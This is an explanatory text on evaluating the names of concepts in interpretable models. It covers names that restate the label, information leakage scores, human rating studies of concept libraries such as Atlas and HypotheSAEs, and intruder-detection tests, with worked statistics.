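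The judge should see the whole concept record, because the name alone may not show that the concept restates the answer. For example, a concept named "Atmosphere" could have the question "Did the reviewer enjoy the visit?", which restates the reviewer's overall verdict.

A language model can check hundreds of records this way, but its answers may depend on the wording of the instruction. If asked "Does this concept reveal the label?", it is likely to wrongly say yes to any strong predictor, including "got food poisoning", while "Is this concept identical to the label?" is likely to get a wrong no for "dining experience". People can make both mistakes too, since "directly" has no agreed boundary. Including a few planted names with known answers will show which mistake a judge tends to make.

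### Predicting the label with and without the concept

Prediction tests replace this judgement with a measurement. Suppose a model must separate 500 reviews with high ratings from 500 with low ratings, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. The analyst trains the final layer several times with different concepts and tests it each time on reviews left out of training.

| Concepts available to the final layer | Accuracy |
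|---|---|
| "Overall satisfaction" alone | 94% |
| All concepts | 95% |
| All except "overall satisfaction" | 86% |
| "Wait over 30 minutes" alone | 58% |

Accuracy with the full vocabulary is 95%, only one percentage point higher than with "overall satisfaction" alone. Without that concept, accuracy falls to 86%, which is the figure to report for "menu variety" and the other concepts that might explain something. Reporting 95% would credit them with accuracy that comes mostly from "overall satisfaction".

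A long wait can be a strong sign of a low rating even though the waiting-time concept scores only 58%, because few reviews mention one. If 1,000 reviews are split evenly between low and high ratings, 100 of them might mention a long wait, and 90 of those might have low ratings. A rule that predicts "low" for reviews that mention a long wait and "high" for the rest would then get 90 low and 490 high reviews right, or 58% of the total.

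Removing one concept at a time can miss restatements when more than one name restates the answer. If the vocabulary also contains "dining experience", accuracy may stay near 95% when either name is removed because the other remains, so neither will seem necessary. The analyst has to remove all the suspected restatements together.

High accuracy from a single concept doesn't prove that it restates the answer. For example, a hotel might sort gu
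messages into urgent and not urgent, and find that the concept "guest is locked out" alone gets 94% right. "Urgent" doesn't mean "locked out", so the manager learns something new, that most urgent messages are about lockouts. Removing the concept would discard the best explanation available.

A name that restates the answer can still score badly if the system measures it poorly. For example, "misleading information" nearly restates the label "fake", but Ludan and colleagues' fake news model, which used hard-to-judge concepts like this one, reached only 75.5% accuracy.

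### A test that uses only the name

A strong cause of the label and a restatement of it can produce the same accuracies, so the analyst also needs a test of meaning. The judge gets the concept record and the definition of the label, but no texts or results, and answers two questions. If the concept is present, does the label follow from the meaning of the words? If the concept is absent, does the opposite label follow?

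If you know whether "overall satisfaction" applies to a review, you know whether the rating is high. Knowing whether "guest is locked out" applies to a message doesn't tell you whether the message is urgent, because a guest could mention a lockout that staff have already dealt with. If "best meal of my life" applies to a review, the rating is almost certainly high, but if it doesn't apply, the rating could be high or low, so this name restates the answer only for the reviews it applies to.

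Whether a concept name restates the label depends on the direction of implication. Every dog is an animal, so the label "dog" implies the concept "animal", but the concept doesn't imply the label. "Animal" was therefore a poor candidate for removal from the CIFAR-10 vocabulary.

Judges may find it easier to invent a counterexample, a believable review in which the concept and the rating disagree, than to reason about whether one implies the other. A long wait followed by five stars is easy to imagine, but a satisfied customer would probably give one star only by mistake. Whether a name restates the label depends on what the label measures. "Food quality" is a reason for an overall rating, but on a site where customers rate the food separately, it would restate the food rating.

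### Borderline names

The error of Ludan and colleagues' Yelp review model dropped markedly when the system added the concept "Customer Recommendation". That concept could be a real finding, or it could just restate the star rating.

The argument for keeping it is that recommending a restaurant and rating it are separate acts. A reader can check the model's evidence by finding the sentence where the reviewer tells people to go. The recommendation can also differ from the rating, as when a reviewer recommends a dull café to parents of small children but gives it two stars.

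The argument against using a reviewer's recommendation to explain their rating is that the two usually express the same opinion. Cold food helps cause a low rating, but advice to stay away is, like the rating, a result of the bad meal. An owner who learns that unhappy customers don't recommend the restaurant still doesn't know what to fix.

| Name | A review in which the concept and the rating disagree | What the concept adds |
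|---|---|---|
| Overall satisfaction | None that makes sense | Nothing |
| Customer recommendation | Suggests a dull café for small children, gives two stars | Another sign of the same opinion |
| Would return | Loved the meal but lives overseas and won't be back, gives five stars | Another sign of the same opinion |
| Met expectations | Expected a bad meal and got one, gives one star | Part of a reason |
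| Food quality | Praises the food, gives one star because of a rude waiter | A reason |

Whether to exclude a doubtful name depends on what the model is for. Someone auditing whether predictions rest on statements in the text can keep "customer recommendation", but someone asking why customers are unhappy should leave it out, or at least report the accuracy without it. Some systems don't need to exclude even plain restatements. *CEIR* (2023), a method for learning representations of images, keeps class-related concepts because they make the representation fuller.

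### Label information in the scores

A concept's scores can carry information about the label even if its name doesn't restate it. This is called information leakage, although some papers, including Ludan and colleagues', also use "leakage" for names that restate the label. For example, the name "generous portions" doesn't mention the rating. But if the system scores it higher in happy reviews than in unhappy ones that describe the same portions, the final layer can recover the rating from those scores.

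An example answer from Ludan and colleagues shows how this can happen in text. For the concept "Price to Quality Ratio", the answer lists six pieces of evidence for a high ratio in a student's review of a light rail line. One is that the student rides free, but others include enjoying sitting instead of driving and finishing a book on the train. Those two are reasons to like the train, so a concept measured this way partly records whether the reviewer was happy.

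Training can also make concept names restate the answer. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class and scored every training text on them by embedding similarity. They then set a concept's score to zero for any text from a different class. Accuracy rose from 93.1% to 98.1% on Yelp reviews and from 90.1% to 94.5% on news topics.

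Sun and colleagues describe this step as correcting wrong scores. Zero is usually right for a stock market concept in a sports article, but a negative review that praises the flavours would also get zero for a positive concept such as "amazing flavors", so the training scores partly encode the class. The network doesn't see the labels of new texts, and the effect is incomplete. In one of their examples, "Amazing flavors" still contributes to the score of a review that the model classifies as negative. Crowd workers rated the match between concepts and texts at 4.12 out of 5, but they saw only the texts with the highest activations, so they would not have seen texts whose scores were wrongly suppressed.

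In some image models, the concept names barely affect accuracy. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) got more than 85% accuracy on 100 classes with random strings as concept names, and again with terms from Roman law. They attribute this to the concept layer and the final layer both being linear. Suppose an image has two internal values, u and v, and two concepts have scores of u + v and u − v. The final layer can recover u by averaging the scores, whatever the concepts are called. Tapli and colleagues add a nonlinear step to the concept layer to prevent this. Limiting the number of concepts behind each prediction also reduces leakage, but the random-word models in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* still did much better than chance.

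A direct check, used in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), is to shuffle the concept labels and retrain the model. If predictions depend on what the concepts mean, accuracy should fall to chance, which is 10% for ten equally common classes.

### The leakage scores

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage by comparing a concept's scores with its reference labels. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

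CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ, y)/H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the system's score, cᵢ is the reference label and y is the task label. The entropy H(y) is the uncertainty about the task label without any information about the text, which is one bit for two equally common labels. The mutual information I is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the model's overall score is the average across concepts.

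Suppose people label 300 of 500 high-rated reviews and 200 of 500 low-rated ones as mentioning generous portions. Their labels provide 0.03 bits of information about the rating. The system gives the same label to 400 of the high-rated reviews and 100 of the low-rated ones, which provides 0.28 bits. The leakage is 0.28 − 0.03 = 0.25 bits, even though the concept name is the same and every score is yes or no.

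Concepts can also leak information about each other. In a cancer model, the score for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) might also contain information about its stage (how far it has spread). The interconcept leakage score for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ, ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ, cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

Some concepts really do occur together, so the measure subtracts the association found in the reference labels and counts only the excess as leakage. The overall score is the average across pairs.

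To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. If the final layer relies on leaked information, this makes its predictions worse. Two models for the same image dataset both had perfect concept accuracy and perfect task accuracy. With the true concepts, one model's task accuracy did not drop, while the other's fell to 67 percentage points below that of a final layer trained on true concepts. Concept accuracy was the same for both models because it only measures whether a score is on the right side of a threshold. For example, scores of 0.9 in happy reviews and 0.7 in unhappy ones would both count as "present".

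Across six versions of three synthetic datasets, none containing text, the concepts-task score correlated with this loss at 0.54 to 0.84, and the interconcept score at 0.48 to 0.86. Leakage increased when training put little weight on getting the concepts right. It usually also increased when the vocabulary lacked concepts the task needed or the final layer was too simple. Models that represent each concept as a vector leaked under every setting Parisini and colleagues tried.

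A name can have a low leakage score and still only restate the answer. If people's labels for "overall satisfaction" match the rating 94% of the time and the system's scores do too, the two terms cancel and the leakage is zero. The formula doesn't use the name, so it can't detect a restatement. A model can also score near zero because it doesn't use its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one model had a concepts-task score of 0.0017, compared with 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, because it predicted the label from the image instead of from the concepts.

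Analysts who have human concept labels can run a rougher check by comparing the accuracy of two predictors, one trained on those labels and the other on the system's scores. If the first reaches 84% and the second 91%, the system's scores probably contain information that people did not mark. Debole and colleagues begin this comparison with the concepts whose true values are least related to the label being predicted, because any advantage for the system's scores is most suspicious there.

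### Whether all leakage is bad

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues against trying to eliminate leakage. Real vocabularies nearly always lack something the task needs, so a model restricted to the named concepts will be less accurate. With suitable training, a model can use some leaked information and still improve when people correct its concepts. The paper adds that no model with an incomplete vocabulary can fully explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks.

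Parisini and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They consider a task unsuitable for this kind of model if no predictor, however complex, can do it well from the true concepts and no further concept labels are available.

Espinosa Zarlenga has the better case when users only need accurate predictions that respond to corrections, but leakage does extra damage when users read the concept names as reasons. If a vocabulary for restaurant reviews has no concept for noise, a model without leakage will make visible errors on reviews of noisy restaurants. A leaky model may get those reviews right by lowering the score for "friendly staff", and the owner will then blame the waiters for a problem caused by noise.

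## Asking people to rate how clear and fitting a name is

One careful person can find names that are vague, combine several concepts or restate a label, but an evaluator has to ask other people to learn whether they will understand the rest. In a rating study, raters see a concept name, the material behind it, or both, and give a score. Such studies are cheap to run, but their results are easy to misinterpret because people tend to accept almost any fluent phrase.

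### What raters see

A name's score depends on what raters see next to it. "Menu variety" may puzzle people on its own, but its meaning seems obvious next to three reviews that praise a long menu, because the reviews supply that meaning.

| Raters see | The score measures | A high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | Whether people understand the phrase | Whether it fits any text |
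| Texts or words alone | Whether the material has a recognisable theme | Whether the system's name describes that theme |
| The name with texts or words | Whether the name fits what they see | Whether people would understand it without examples, and whether it fits other texts |

Readers of an explanation usually see the names without the texts, so a study should include ratings of the names alone. If the same people also rate how well the names fit the texts, they have to rate the names alone first, because having seen the texts could influence those ratings.

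Some studies have people rate features without naming them. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), twelve raters judged whether each of 342 features from two language models had an explanation for its behaviour, particularly on the examples that activated it most. It makes sense to ask this before naming a feature, since some features have no single theme.

### The question, the scale and the raters

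Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, presented HypotheSAEs, a tool that looks for properties of texts that predict an outcome, such as which of two headlines gets more clicks. It finds features with a sparse autoencoder, keeps those that predict the outcome, and has a language model name them. Three computational social scientists, none of them authors of the paper, answered two yes-or-no questions about each name:

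- Helpful: does it help you understand what predicts the outcome, and is it something you would want to explore further, and could?
- Interpretable: is it clear what it means, and can you apply it to new examples easily and unambiguously?

Both questions are double-barrelled. A rater may understand "includes an inspiring transformation", a name from one of the rival tools in the comparison, but doubt that two people would apply it to the same headlines. Under the instructions, raters should answer no if applying the name would often be subjective, but an evaluator can't tell from a no whether the meaning or the application was the problem. An evaluator who plans to repair the names should ask about each separately, for example "How clear is the meaning of this phrase?" and "How easily could you decide whether a new review has this property?"

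Yes-or-no answers are quick to give and easy to combine by majority vote, but they don't distinguish a slightly awkward name from a hopeless one. A five-point scale does, provided each point has a description. Without a separate "don't know" option, a 3 can mean either "half of these words fit" or "I don't know this subject".

The success rate also depends on the cut-off. The AI company Guide Labs built Atlas, a library of 33,732 concepts for annotating the training data of language models. In one check, a language model scored how relevant concepts were to passages of text from 1 to 5, and people scored a small sample about 0.4 points higher than the model did. Guide Labs counted scores of 2 or more as successes, although the instructions defined 2 as a weak or tangential connection. By that standard, 98% of the model's scores passed, while the average score was 3.50. An evaluator should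 choose the cut-off before seeing the results and publish the full distribution of scores.

The best raters are people like those who will use the names. Movva and colleagues' tool is meant for researchers, so they asked researchers to rate its names. Ordinary diners could rate names for restaurant reviews. Raters are harder to choose for a library like Atlas, which covers mathematics, medicine and law, because someone outside a field may give a name a low score only because the subject is unfamiliar. The evaluator can assign names in each field to people who know it, or have raters record how familiar they are with the subject. Experts may rate vague names too generously, since they can fill the gaps from their own knowledge.

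### Writing a name is harder than approving one

Suppose raters see the words "candles", "sister", "parking", "refund" and "Tuesday" under the name "disappointing birthday dinner". Many will find the name plausible because the candles and the sister suggest a birthday, the refund suggests disappointment, and none of the words contradicts the name. Without seeing the name, one rater might label the words "birthdays", another might write "complaints", and a third might write nothing.

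*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that people can call a label reasonable without checking whether they would have reached it themselves. A rater who is shown a name only has to find some connection between it and the evidence, and has the name as a hint, whereas a rater who writes a name has to find the theme without help. Guide Labs had good reason to worry about this difference, because a language model wrote the names in Atlas. The model attached short tags to 44 million passages, software grouped the tags by similarity, and the model then named each group from a sample of its tags.

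Guide Labs therefore began its human study by asking people to write names. It sampled 100 concepts, ten from each of the nine largest branches of its subject classification and ten from the rest. For each concept, annotators saw only a list of words that were unusually common in the passages assigned to it. Guide Labs ranked the words by lift:

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

P(w | c) is the share of concept c's passages that contain the word w, and P(w) is the share of all passages that contain it. If "corkage" appears in 6% of passages about wine service and in 0.2% of all passages, its lift is 6 / 0.2 = 30. "The" appears in nearly every passage, so its lift is about 1.

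Lift can also rank a rare word too highly because of a chance occurrence. If 1% of all passages are about wine service, a misspelling that occurs once in the whole collection, in one of those passages, has a lift of 100 and would rank above "corkage". Guide Labs removed such words by requiring a minimum number of occurrences. It also merged different forms of a word, such as "wait" and "waited".

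Nine annotators gave 303 responses, with a median of three per concept. For each response, they named a list of words and rated the list's coherence from 1 (no recognisable concept) to 5 (the words clearly belong to a single concept).

| Coherence rating | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| 4 or 5, recognisable | 55% |
| 3, borderline | 27% |
| 1 or 2, incoherent or noisy | 17% |

The mean rating was 3.52. Some of the low ratings may come from the word lists instead of the concepts, because a theme that is obvious in a paragraph can disappear when only the paragraph's unusual words remain. A high rating doesn't prove that people saw the same theme. Two annotators could both give a 5 even if one wrote "wine service" and the other wrote "restaurant prices", so a study should also compare the names they write.

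### How many raters are enough

The annotators often disagreed about coherence. The intraclass correlation was 0.43, which means an estimated 43% of the variation in scores came from differences between word lists and the other 57% from differences between people rating the same list. On the simpler question of whether a list deserved at least a 4, annotators were unanimous for 53% of concepts. If three people each said yes at random 55% of the time, they would be unanimous for about 26%.

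An average over several raters is more reliable than one person's score. If r is the intraclass correlation for a single rating, the reliability of the average of k ratings is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.43, the average rating has a reliability of 0.69 with three raters, 0.82 with six and 0.86 with eight. Three raters are too few to decide with much confidence which names to delete, and six or more would be better. Fewer raters are needed for clearer material, where r is higher.

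When comparing two ways of naming concepts, it is usually better to rate more names than to collect more ratings of each. For example, if 300 ratings had the same spread and intraclass correlation as those in the Atlas study, the standard error of the overall average would be about 0.06 points with each rating for a different name. It would be 0.08 points for 100 names with three raters each, and 0.13 for 30 names with ten raters each.

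If only one person rates each name, a strict rater might happen to get most of the names from one method, making that method look worse. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* avoided this by giving every rater equal numbers of features from the old and new methods, taken from the same places in the language model. The raters saw the features in random order and didn't know which method had produced them. A rater's strictness then affects both methods about equally, although a single rating is still weak evidence about any one feature.

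### Distractors and blind comparison

Raters who give a vocabulary an average of 4.0 out of 5 for fit may rate every name highly. The evaluator can test this by adding distractors, which are deliberately wrong names. If the distractors average 2.1, the raters were clearly telling right names from wrong ones, but if they average 3.8, the 4.0 is nearly worthless as evidence.

Distractors are more useful when they are closer to the right name. Raters can easily reject "slow service" for a list of words about wine, so random distractors mostly catch raters who aren't paying attention. If the right name is "wine service", "wine prices" is harder to reject and better tests whether the right name is specific. But a distractor that is too close may also fit the concept, in which case raters who accept it haven't made a mistake.

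Ratings can also show whether a name is too vague. Some raters see the name "interesting aspects" with texts that activate its concept, and others see it with texts from a different concept. If both groups rate its fit at 3.9, the name doesn't distinguish between the two sets of texts.

In the second phase of Guide Labs' study, eight annotators saw the word lists for 34 concepts, each with five candidate names, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each name fit the words. The candidates were the Atlas name, two names that people had written in the first phase, and two distractors from elsewhere in the library. One distractor was the name of a concept with a similar embedding, and the other came from a nearby place in the subject classification. If there was no second human name, Guide Labs used a deliberately generic one instead.

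Annotators didn't know where any name came from, saw the candidate names in random order, and never rated a name they had written. They gave 1,025 ratings in this phase.

| Candidate | Mean fit | Number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Atlas name | 3.98 | 205 |
| Human name | 3.50 | 402 |
| Distractor with a similar embedding | 2.72 | 205 |
| Distractor from nearby in the classification | 2.08 | 205 |
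| Generic filler | 1.62 | 8 |

The distractors make the 3.98 much more convincing, because they show that raters used the lower half of the scale when a name was wrong, even if it came from a related concept. Raters were also fairly critical of one another's names, and 37% of the ratings they gave to human names were 3 or less.

Even when names are blinded by removing the label "written by AI", raters will soon guess which are the machine's if those are all capitalised noun phrases and the human ones contain typing errors. An evaluator can correct spelling and standardise capitals without changing anyone's wording. Length is harder to standardise, so the evaluator should at least report it. In the Atlas study, the human names averaged 4.1 words, and the language model was instructed to use between one and six.

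### What the Atlas comparison means

Averages treat the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how people use the scale. The 1,025 ratings also came from only eight people, so one generous rater would raise many scores at once. Guide Labs therefore fitted an ordinal model, which assumes only that the scores are in order. Each candidate has a hidden degree of fit η, and four thresholds, τ₁ to τ₄, divide it into the five scores:

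P(score ≤ k) = 1 / (1 + e^(η − τₖ))

The value of η depends on the type of name, with adjustments for the rater, the concept, the individual name and the rating occasion. A name that fits better has a higher η and is less likely to get a low score.

According to the model, the odds of scoring above any given threshold are 2.38 times as high for an Atlas name as for a human name. Human names got a 4 or 5 in 63% of ratings, so their odds of a 4 or 5 were 0.63/0.37, or 1.70. Multiplying by 2.38 gives odds of 4.05, or a probability of about 80%, which is close to the 79% observed for Atlas names. The 95% credible interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.23 to 4.01, so Atlas names very probably have an advantage, though it may be small or large.

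A simpler calculation pairs each rating of a human name with a rating of the Atlas name for the same words. With ties split evenly, the Atlas name is rated higher with a probability of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.66), where 0.50 would mean no difference. The machine's names were rated higher on average, but a human name often did as well or better.

The language model named each concept from dozens of tags, while the annotators had only the word list. But raters saw that same list, which gave the annotators an advantage. The result doesn't show that Atlas names are better than names written by specialists who had read the passages.

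The language model's names were rated higher than human names by 0.22 points for the least coherent word lists, 0.54 for the middle group and 0.52 for the most coherent. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* interprets this as a sign that the model's names follow real patterns. That seems right, because a model that wrote plausible names for everything would probably have about as large a lead on lists that made little sense. However, dividing 34 concepts into three groups leaves few in each.

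The 34 concepts are about 0.1% of the library and weren't a simple random sample. Science makes up 38% of the library but only 10% of the 100 concepts originally drawn, so the averages don't estimate the quality of the library as a whole. Even if the 34 had been a random sample and every name had been good, up to about 9% of the library, or some 3,000 names, could still be bad. All eight annotators rated the same 20 concepts, which account for 800 of the 1,025 ratings. The other 14 concepts had about three raters each.

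Guide Labs calculates that the study had a more than 99% chance of detecting the difference it found. This adds little, because the calculation assumes the observed difference is the true one. It is also about the average difference between machine and human names, so it can't show whether a particular name is good.

Another limit is that raters judged the names against words instead of documents. The words "refund", "cold", "manager" and "apologise" fit the name "complaints about restaurants", but the passages might come from a training manual for waiters. A rater who sees only the words can't notice this error. Guide Labs also made the library and ran the study itself. Blinding makes it hard for the raters to favour Atlas, but Guide Labs still designed the study and chose the sample, the evidence and the distractors. An outside group could repeat the second phase with a few hundred new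 concepts and show raters passages next to the words.

### Clear names that don't help

HypotheSAEs' ratings are useful because they separate clarity from helpfulness. Movva and colleagues compared their tool with three others on headlines and on speeches to the US Congress, with 20 names per tool for each collection. Raters saw, in random order, only the 62 names that significantly predicted the outcome on new texts when combined with the same tool's other names. The majority of three raters decided each answer.

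Raters found 29 of HypotheSAEs' 30 names interpretable, 24 helpful and 23 both. So six names were clear but unhelpful, and one was helpful but unclear. If the study had asked only about clarity, it would have missed that six names were unhelpful.

The next-best tool, BERTopic, had 11 significant names, of which seven passed both tests. That is a pass rate of 64%, compared with 77% for HypotheSAEs, but with so few names the gap could easily be chance. HypotheSAEs had more good names mainly because it found more predictive concepts, which is valuable but isn't evidence that it names each concept better. The study had no planted distractors, though the names from other tools partly filled that role, since raters rejected several of them.

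A name can be clear but concern something the reader doesn't care about. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) lists "a person named Katie or Kathryn" among the concepts that a sparse autoencoder found in speeches to Congress. The name is easy to understand, but few people studying party politics will learn anything from it. Another name from the speeches, "contains the phrase 'I ask unanimous consent'", is also clear. Speeches with that phrase were 30 percentage points more likely to come from a Republican, probably because Republicans controlled both chambers in those years and handled more of the routine business, which is little evidence of what they believed.

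Other clear names leave out information the reader needs. In an older study of congressional speeches, the phrase "oil companies" marked Democratic speakers. Movva and colleagues note that the phrase alone doesn't show whether the speakers were attacking the companies or defending them. HypotheSAEs' version, "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices", shows that they were attacking them.

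Their results for Yelp restaurant reviews include several other kinds of unhelpful names. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in star ratings that the concept explains by itself.

| Name | Difference in average stars when present | R² | What an owner learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Comments on portion size" | +0.02 | 0.00 | Almost nothing, since praise and complaints both count |
| "Expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" | −2.42 | 0.67 | That unhappy customers give low ratings |
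| "Uses exclamation marks enthusiastically to convey positive sentiment" | +1.41 | 0.23 | How happy customers write |
| "Mentions food poisoning or symptoms of foodborne illness" | −2.32 | 0.02 | A specific problem to fix |

The first name would be more useful if it gave a direction. The same tool also produced "describes generosity in portion sizes", and reviews with that property averaged 0.69 stars more than reviews without it. The second name restates the label, as Movva and colleagues point out. The food poisoning concept explains only 2% of the variation because few reviews mention it, so ranking names by how much they explain would put it near the bottom, even though it is the one an owner most needs to see.

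Movva and colleagues left the Yelp names out to reduce the raters' workload, so nobody rated these four names for helpfulness. The Yelp results include the names that most plainly restate the label, and it would be useful to know whether raters reject them. Some raters might well call "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" helpful, because it predicts the review's rating so well.

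Whether a name is helpful also depends on what the reader already knows. Peng and colleagues give the example of surprise, which every researcher understands, though some may not know that surprise in a headline predicts clicks. The discovery is the connection with clicks, so a rater who sees only the word "surprise" cannot judge its value. Raters should therefore see the name with the outcome it predicts and the direction of the effect.

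Raters also need to know what the names are for. "A person named Katie or Kathryn" matters little in a study of congressional speeches, but it would be the most important name in the vocabulary if that concept lowered the scores a hiring model gave to job applications.

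## Testing recognition with questions that have a right answer

Recognition tests ask readers questions that have a right answer and compare the share of correct answers with the share expected from guessing. For example, a reader may have to pick out the one review that doesn't belong with three others, and will usually get it wrong if the three have no recognisable theme. A rating can't be checked this way, because a rater who gives "slow service" 4 out of 5 is stating an opinion.

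### Finding the intruder

In intruder detection, people see several items that share a concept and one that doesn't, and pick the odd one out. With four items, guessing is right 25% of the time.

Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, used questions with a right answer to test topic models. A topic model finds topics in a collection, each a list of words with probabilities, and describes every document as a mixture of them. In the word intrusion task, people saw a topic's five most probable words mixed with one intruder, and had to pick out the intruder. "Apple" is easy to find among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow", but people can only guess when the words are "car", "teacher", "platypus", "agile", "blue" and "Zaire". The intruder had a low probability in the tested topic, so it was unlikely to belong there, and a high probability in some other topic, so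 people couldn't pick it out just because it was rare.

Eight workers answered each question, and a topic's score was the share who found the intruder. One topic contained the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which was one of the topic's own words, so the topic scored at most one in eight. The wrong answers are more informative than the score because they show that four of the words belong together and the fifth is a mistake. Evaluators should therefore record which words people chose.

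A second task, topic intrusion, tests whether topics suit a document. Workers read the title and first sentences, then saw four topics as lists of eight words. Three were the document's main topics, and the fourth was one with little weight in it. A wrong answer cost more if the chosen topic had a large share of the document:

score = log(share of the true intruder / share of the chosen topic)

A correct answer scores 0. If the intruder has a 1% share, choosing a topic with a 2% share scores −0.7, and choosing one with a 20% share scores −3.0. Workers' choices matched the model's closely on the Wikipedia article "Lindy Hop", which has one clear subject, and poorly on "Book", which covers history, science and commerce.

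Researchers at the time usually judged topic models by statistical fit, which is how probable a model makes documents it hasn't seen. Chang and colleagues compared three kinds of topic model on newspaper and encyclopedia articles. The correlated topic model usually fit best but did worst on the tests with people, and better fit generally went with lower scores on word intrusion. Choosing a model by its fit can therefore lead to topics that people find harder to recognise. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the correlated topic model because, as Chang and colleagues point out, its topics are related to one another, so an intruder from a related topic may be harder to spot.

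Human accuracy can also rise with model fit. In *Topics, Concepts, and Measurement*, Ying, Montgomery and Stewart (2021) fitted five topic models to 163,642 Facebook posts by US senators. Single-word intruders proved too hard for many workers, so the researchers instead showed four sets of four words, three sets from one topic and one from another. On this task, the models ranked in the same order by human accuracy as by fit. Workers found nearly 85% of the intruders for the best model, which had 100 topics, and did worst on a model whose training the researchers had deliberately stopped too early.

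### Intruders among texts

Concept names usually describe texts, so later studies have used passages instead of word lists. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested features from sparse autoencoders without naming them. Each question had five short excerpts. Four activated the feature at about the same strength, and the fifth, the intruder, activated other features but not this one. Highlights marked the words that activated the feature in the four excerpts and random words in the intruder.

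The two researchers answered the questions themselves, so the participants were unusually expert. Across 56 features, they found the intruder 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Accuracy averaged 78% on the excerpts that made a feature fire most strongly, so a test that uses only the strongest examples makes a concept look more coherent than it is across its full range.

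Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, ranked the features much as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.85, although people usually found more intruders than Claude did. In a smaller comparison on 40 features, two people's scores correlated at 0.87 with each other, and at 0.86 and 0.69 with Claude's. Those figures are less certain because each feature had only three to five questions. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B found only 27% of the intruders, and its scores correlated less closely with people's, at 0.64.

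*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses intruder tests to compare whole systems, including its own, ECO-Concept, which learns 20 concepts while it learns to classify texts. During training, one language model summarises each concept from its strongest examples, and another uses the summary to highlight matching words in other examples. ECO-Concept then adjusts its concepts so that its own highlights are closer to the language model's, which favours concepts that are easy to put into words.

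The intruder test covered every concept from four systems on seven classification tasks. Each question showed four highlighted examples, and three participants answered it. The 42 participants came from the survey platform Prolific and had to pass a screening test.

| Task | Cockatiel | Concept-Shap | ProtoTEx | ECO-Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | 67% | 55% | 50% | 77% |
| Beer reviews | 63% | 48% | 50% | 75% |
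| Hotel reviews | 67% | 48% | 48% | 77% |
| Film reviews | 83% | 63% | 68% | 90% |
| News topics | 77% | 68% | 75% | 90% |
| Real and fake news on Twitter | 85% | 85% | 73% | 87% |
| Purposes of scientific citations | 68% | 43% | 35% | 70% |
| Average | 73% | 59% | 57% | 81% |

ECO-Concept came first in every task, but some of its leads were tiny. With 20 concepts and three workers, each percentage is based on about 60 answers, so its lead over Cockatiel on the Twitter and citation tasks is a single answer. Across all seven tasks, its lead is about 33 answers out of 420, which is unlikely to be due to chance. ProtoTEx's 35% on citations is about 21 correct answers. Guessing would produce 15 on average, and 21 or more about one time in twenty.

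The same participants rated the concepts from 1 to 5 for consistency, clarity, relevance to the task and comprehensibility, after seeing three examples and a summary. ECO-Concept had the highest ratings on all four criteria in every task, and ProtoTEx had the lowest in most. ECO-Concept's ratings may be slightly inflated, because GPT-4o summarised each of its concepts from ten examples but used only five for each of the other systems' concepts. That difference couldn't affect the intruder test, which relied on the examples themselves.

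### How many questions are enough

Suppose people find the intruder in 60% of questions about one concept, with four items per question. How strong this is as evidence that they aren't just guessing depends on the number of questions. Three correct answers out of five is 60%, but someone who guesses will get at least three right about 10% of the time. The chance of guessing at least six out of ten correctly is about 2%, and the chance of guessing at least twelve out of twenty is about 0.1%.

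That calculation assumes a result of exactly 60%. When planning a study, the evaluator also has to allow for the chance that people whose true rate is 60% will score lower. The table uses the lowest pass mark that a guesser would reach less than 5% of the time.

| Questions | Correct answers needed | Chance that a guesser passes | Chance of passing at a true rate of 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1.6% | 34% |
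| 10 | 6 | 2.0% | 63% |
| 15 | 8 | 1.7% | 79% |
| 20 | 9 | 4.1% | 94% |

Twenty questions per concept is a reasonable number, and five is too few. The questions should all be different, because one odd review may help or mislead everyone who answers the same question. If guessers reach the pass mark 4% of the time, about one concept in a vocabulary of 30 would pass even if all 30 were meaningless.

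Distinguishing between two systems that both perform well takes far more data. An evaluator needs about 360 independent answers per system to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true accuracy rates of 60% and 70%.

### How the intruder sets the difficulty

An accuracy of 90% means little without knowing what the intruders were like. Suppose three reviews complain about a long wait. The fourth could be any of these:

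- A five-star review that praises the wine. Readers can find it by its cheerful tone without noticing that the others mention waiting.
- A complaint about cold soup. Readers have to notice what the other complaints are about.
- A complaint that the waiters rushed the meal. Readers have to notice that the others object to slowness, and that speed alone isn't the theme.

If people find the first intruder and miss the other two, the texts in the group may share only customer dissatisfaction. An evaluator can make intruders harder to spot by matching them to the other texts in length, star rating and subject. Reporting accuracy separately for near and distant intruders shows how fine a distinction the concept supports.

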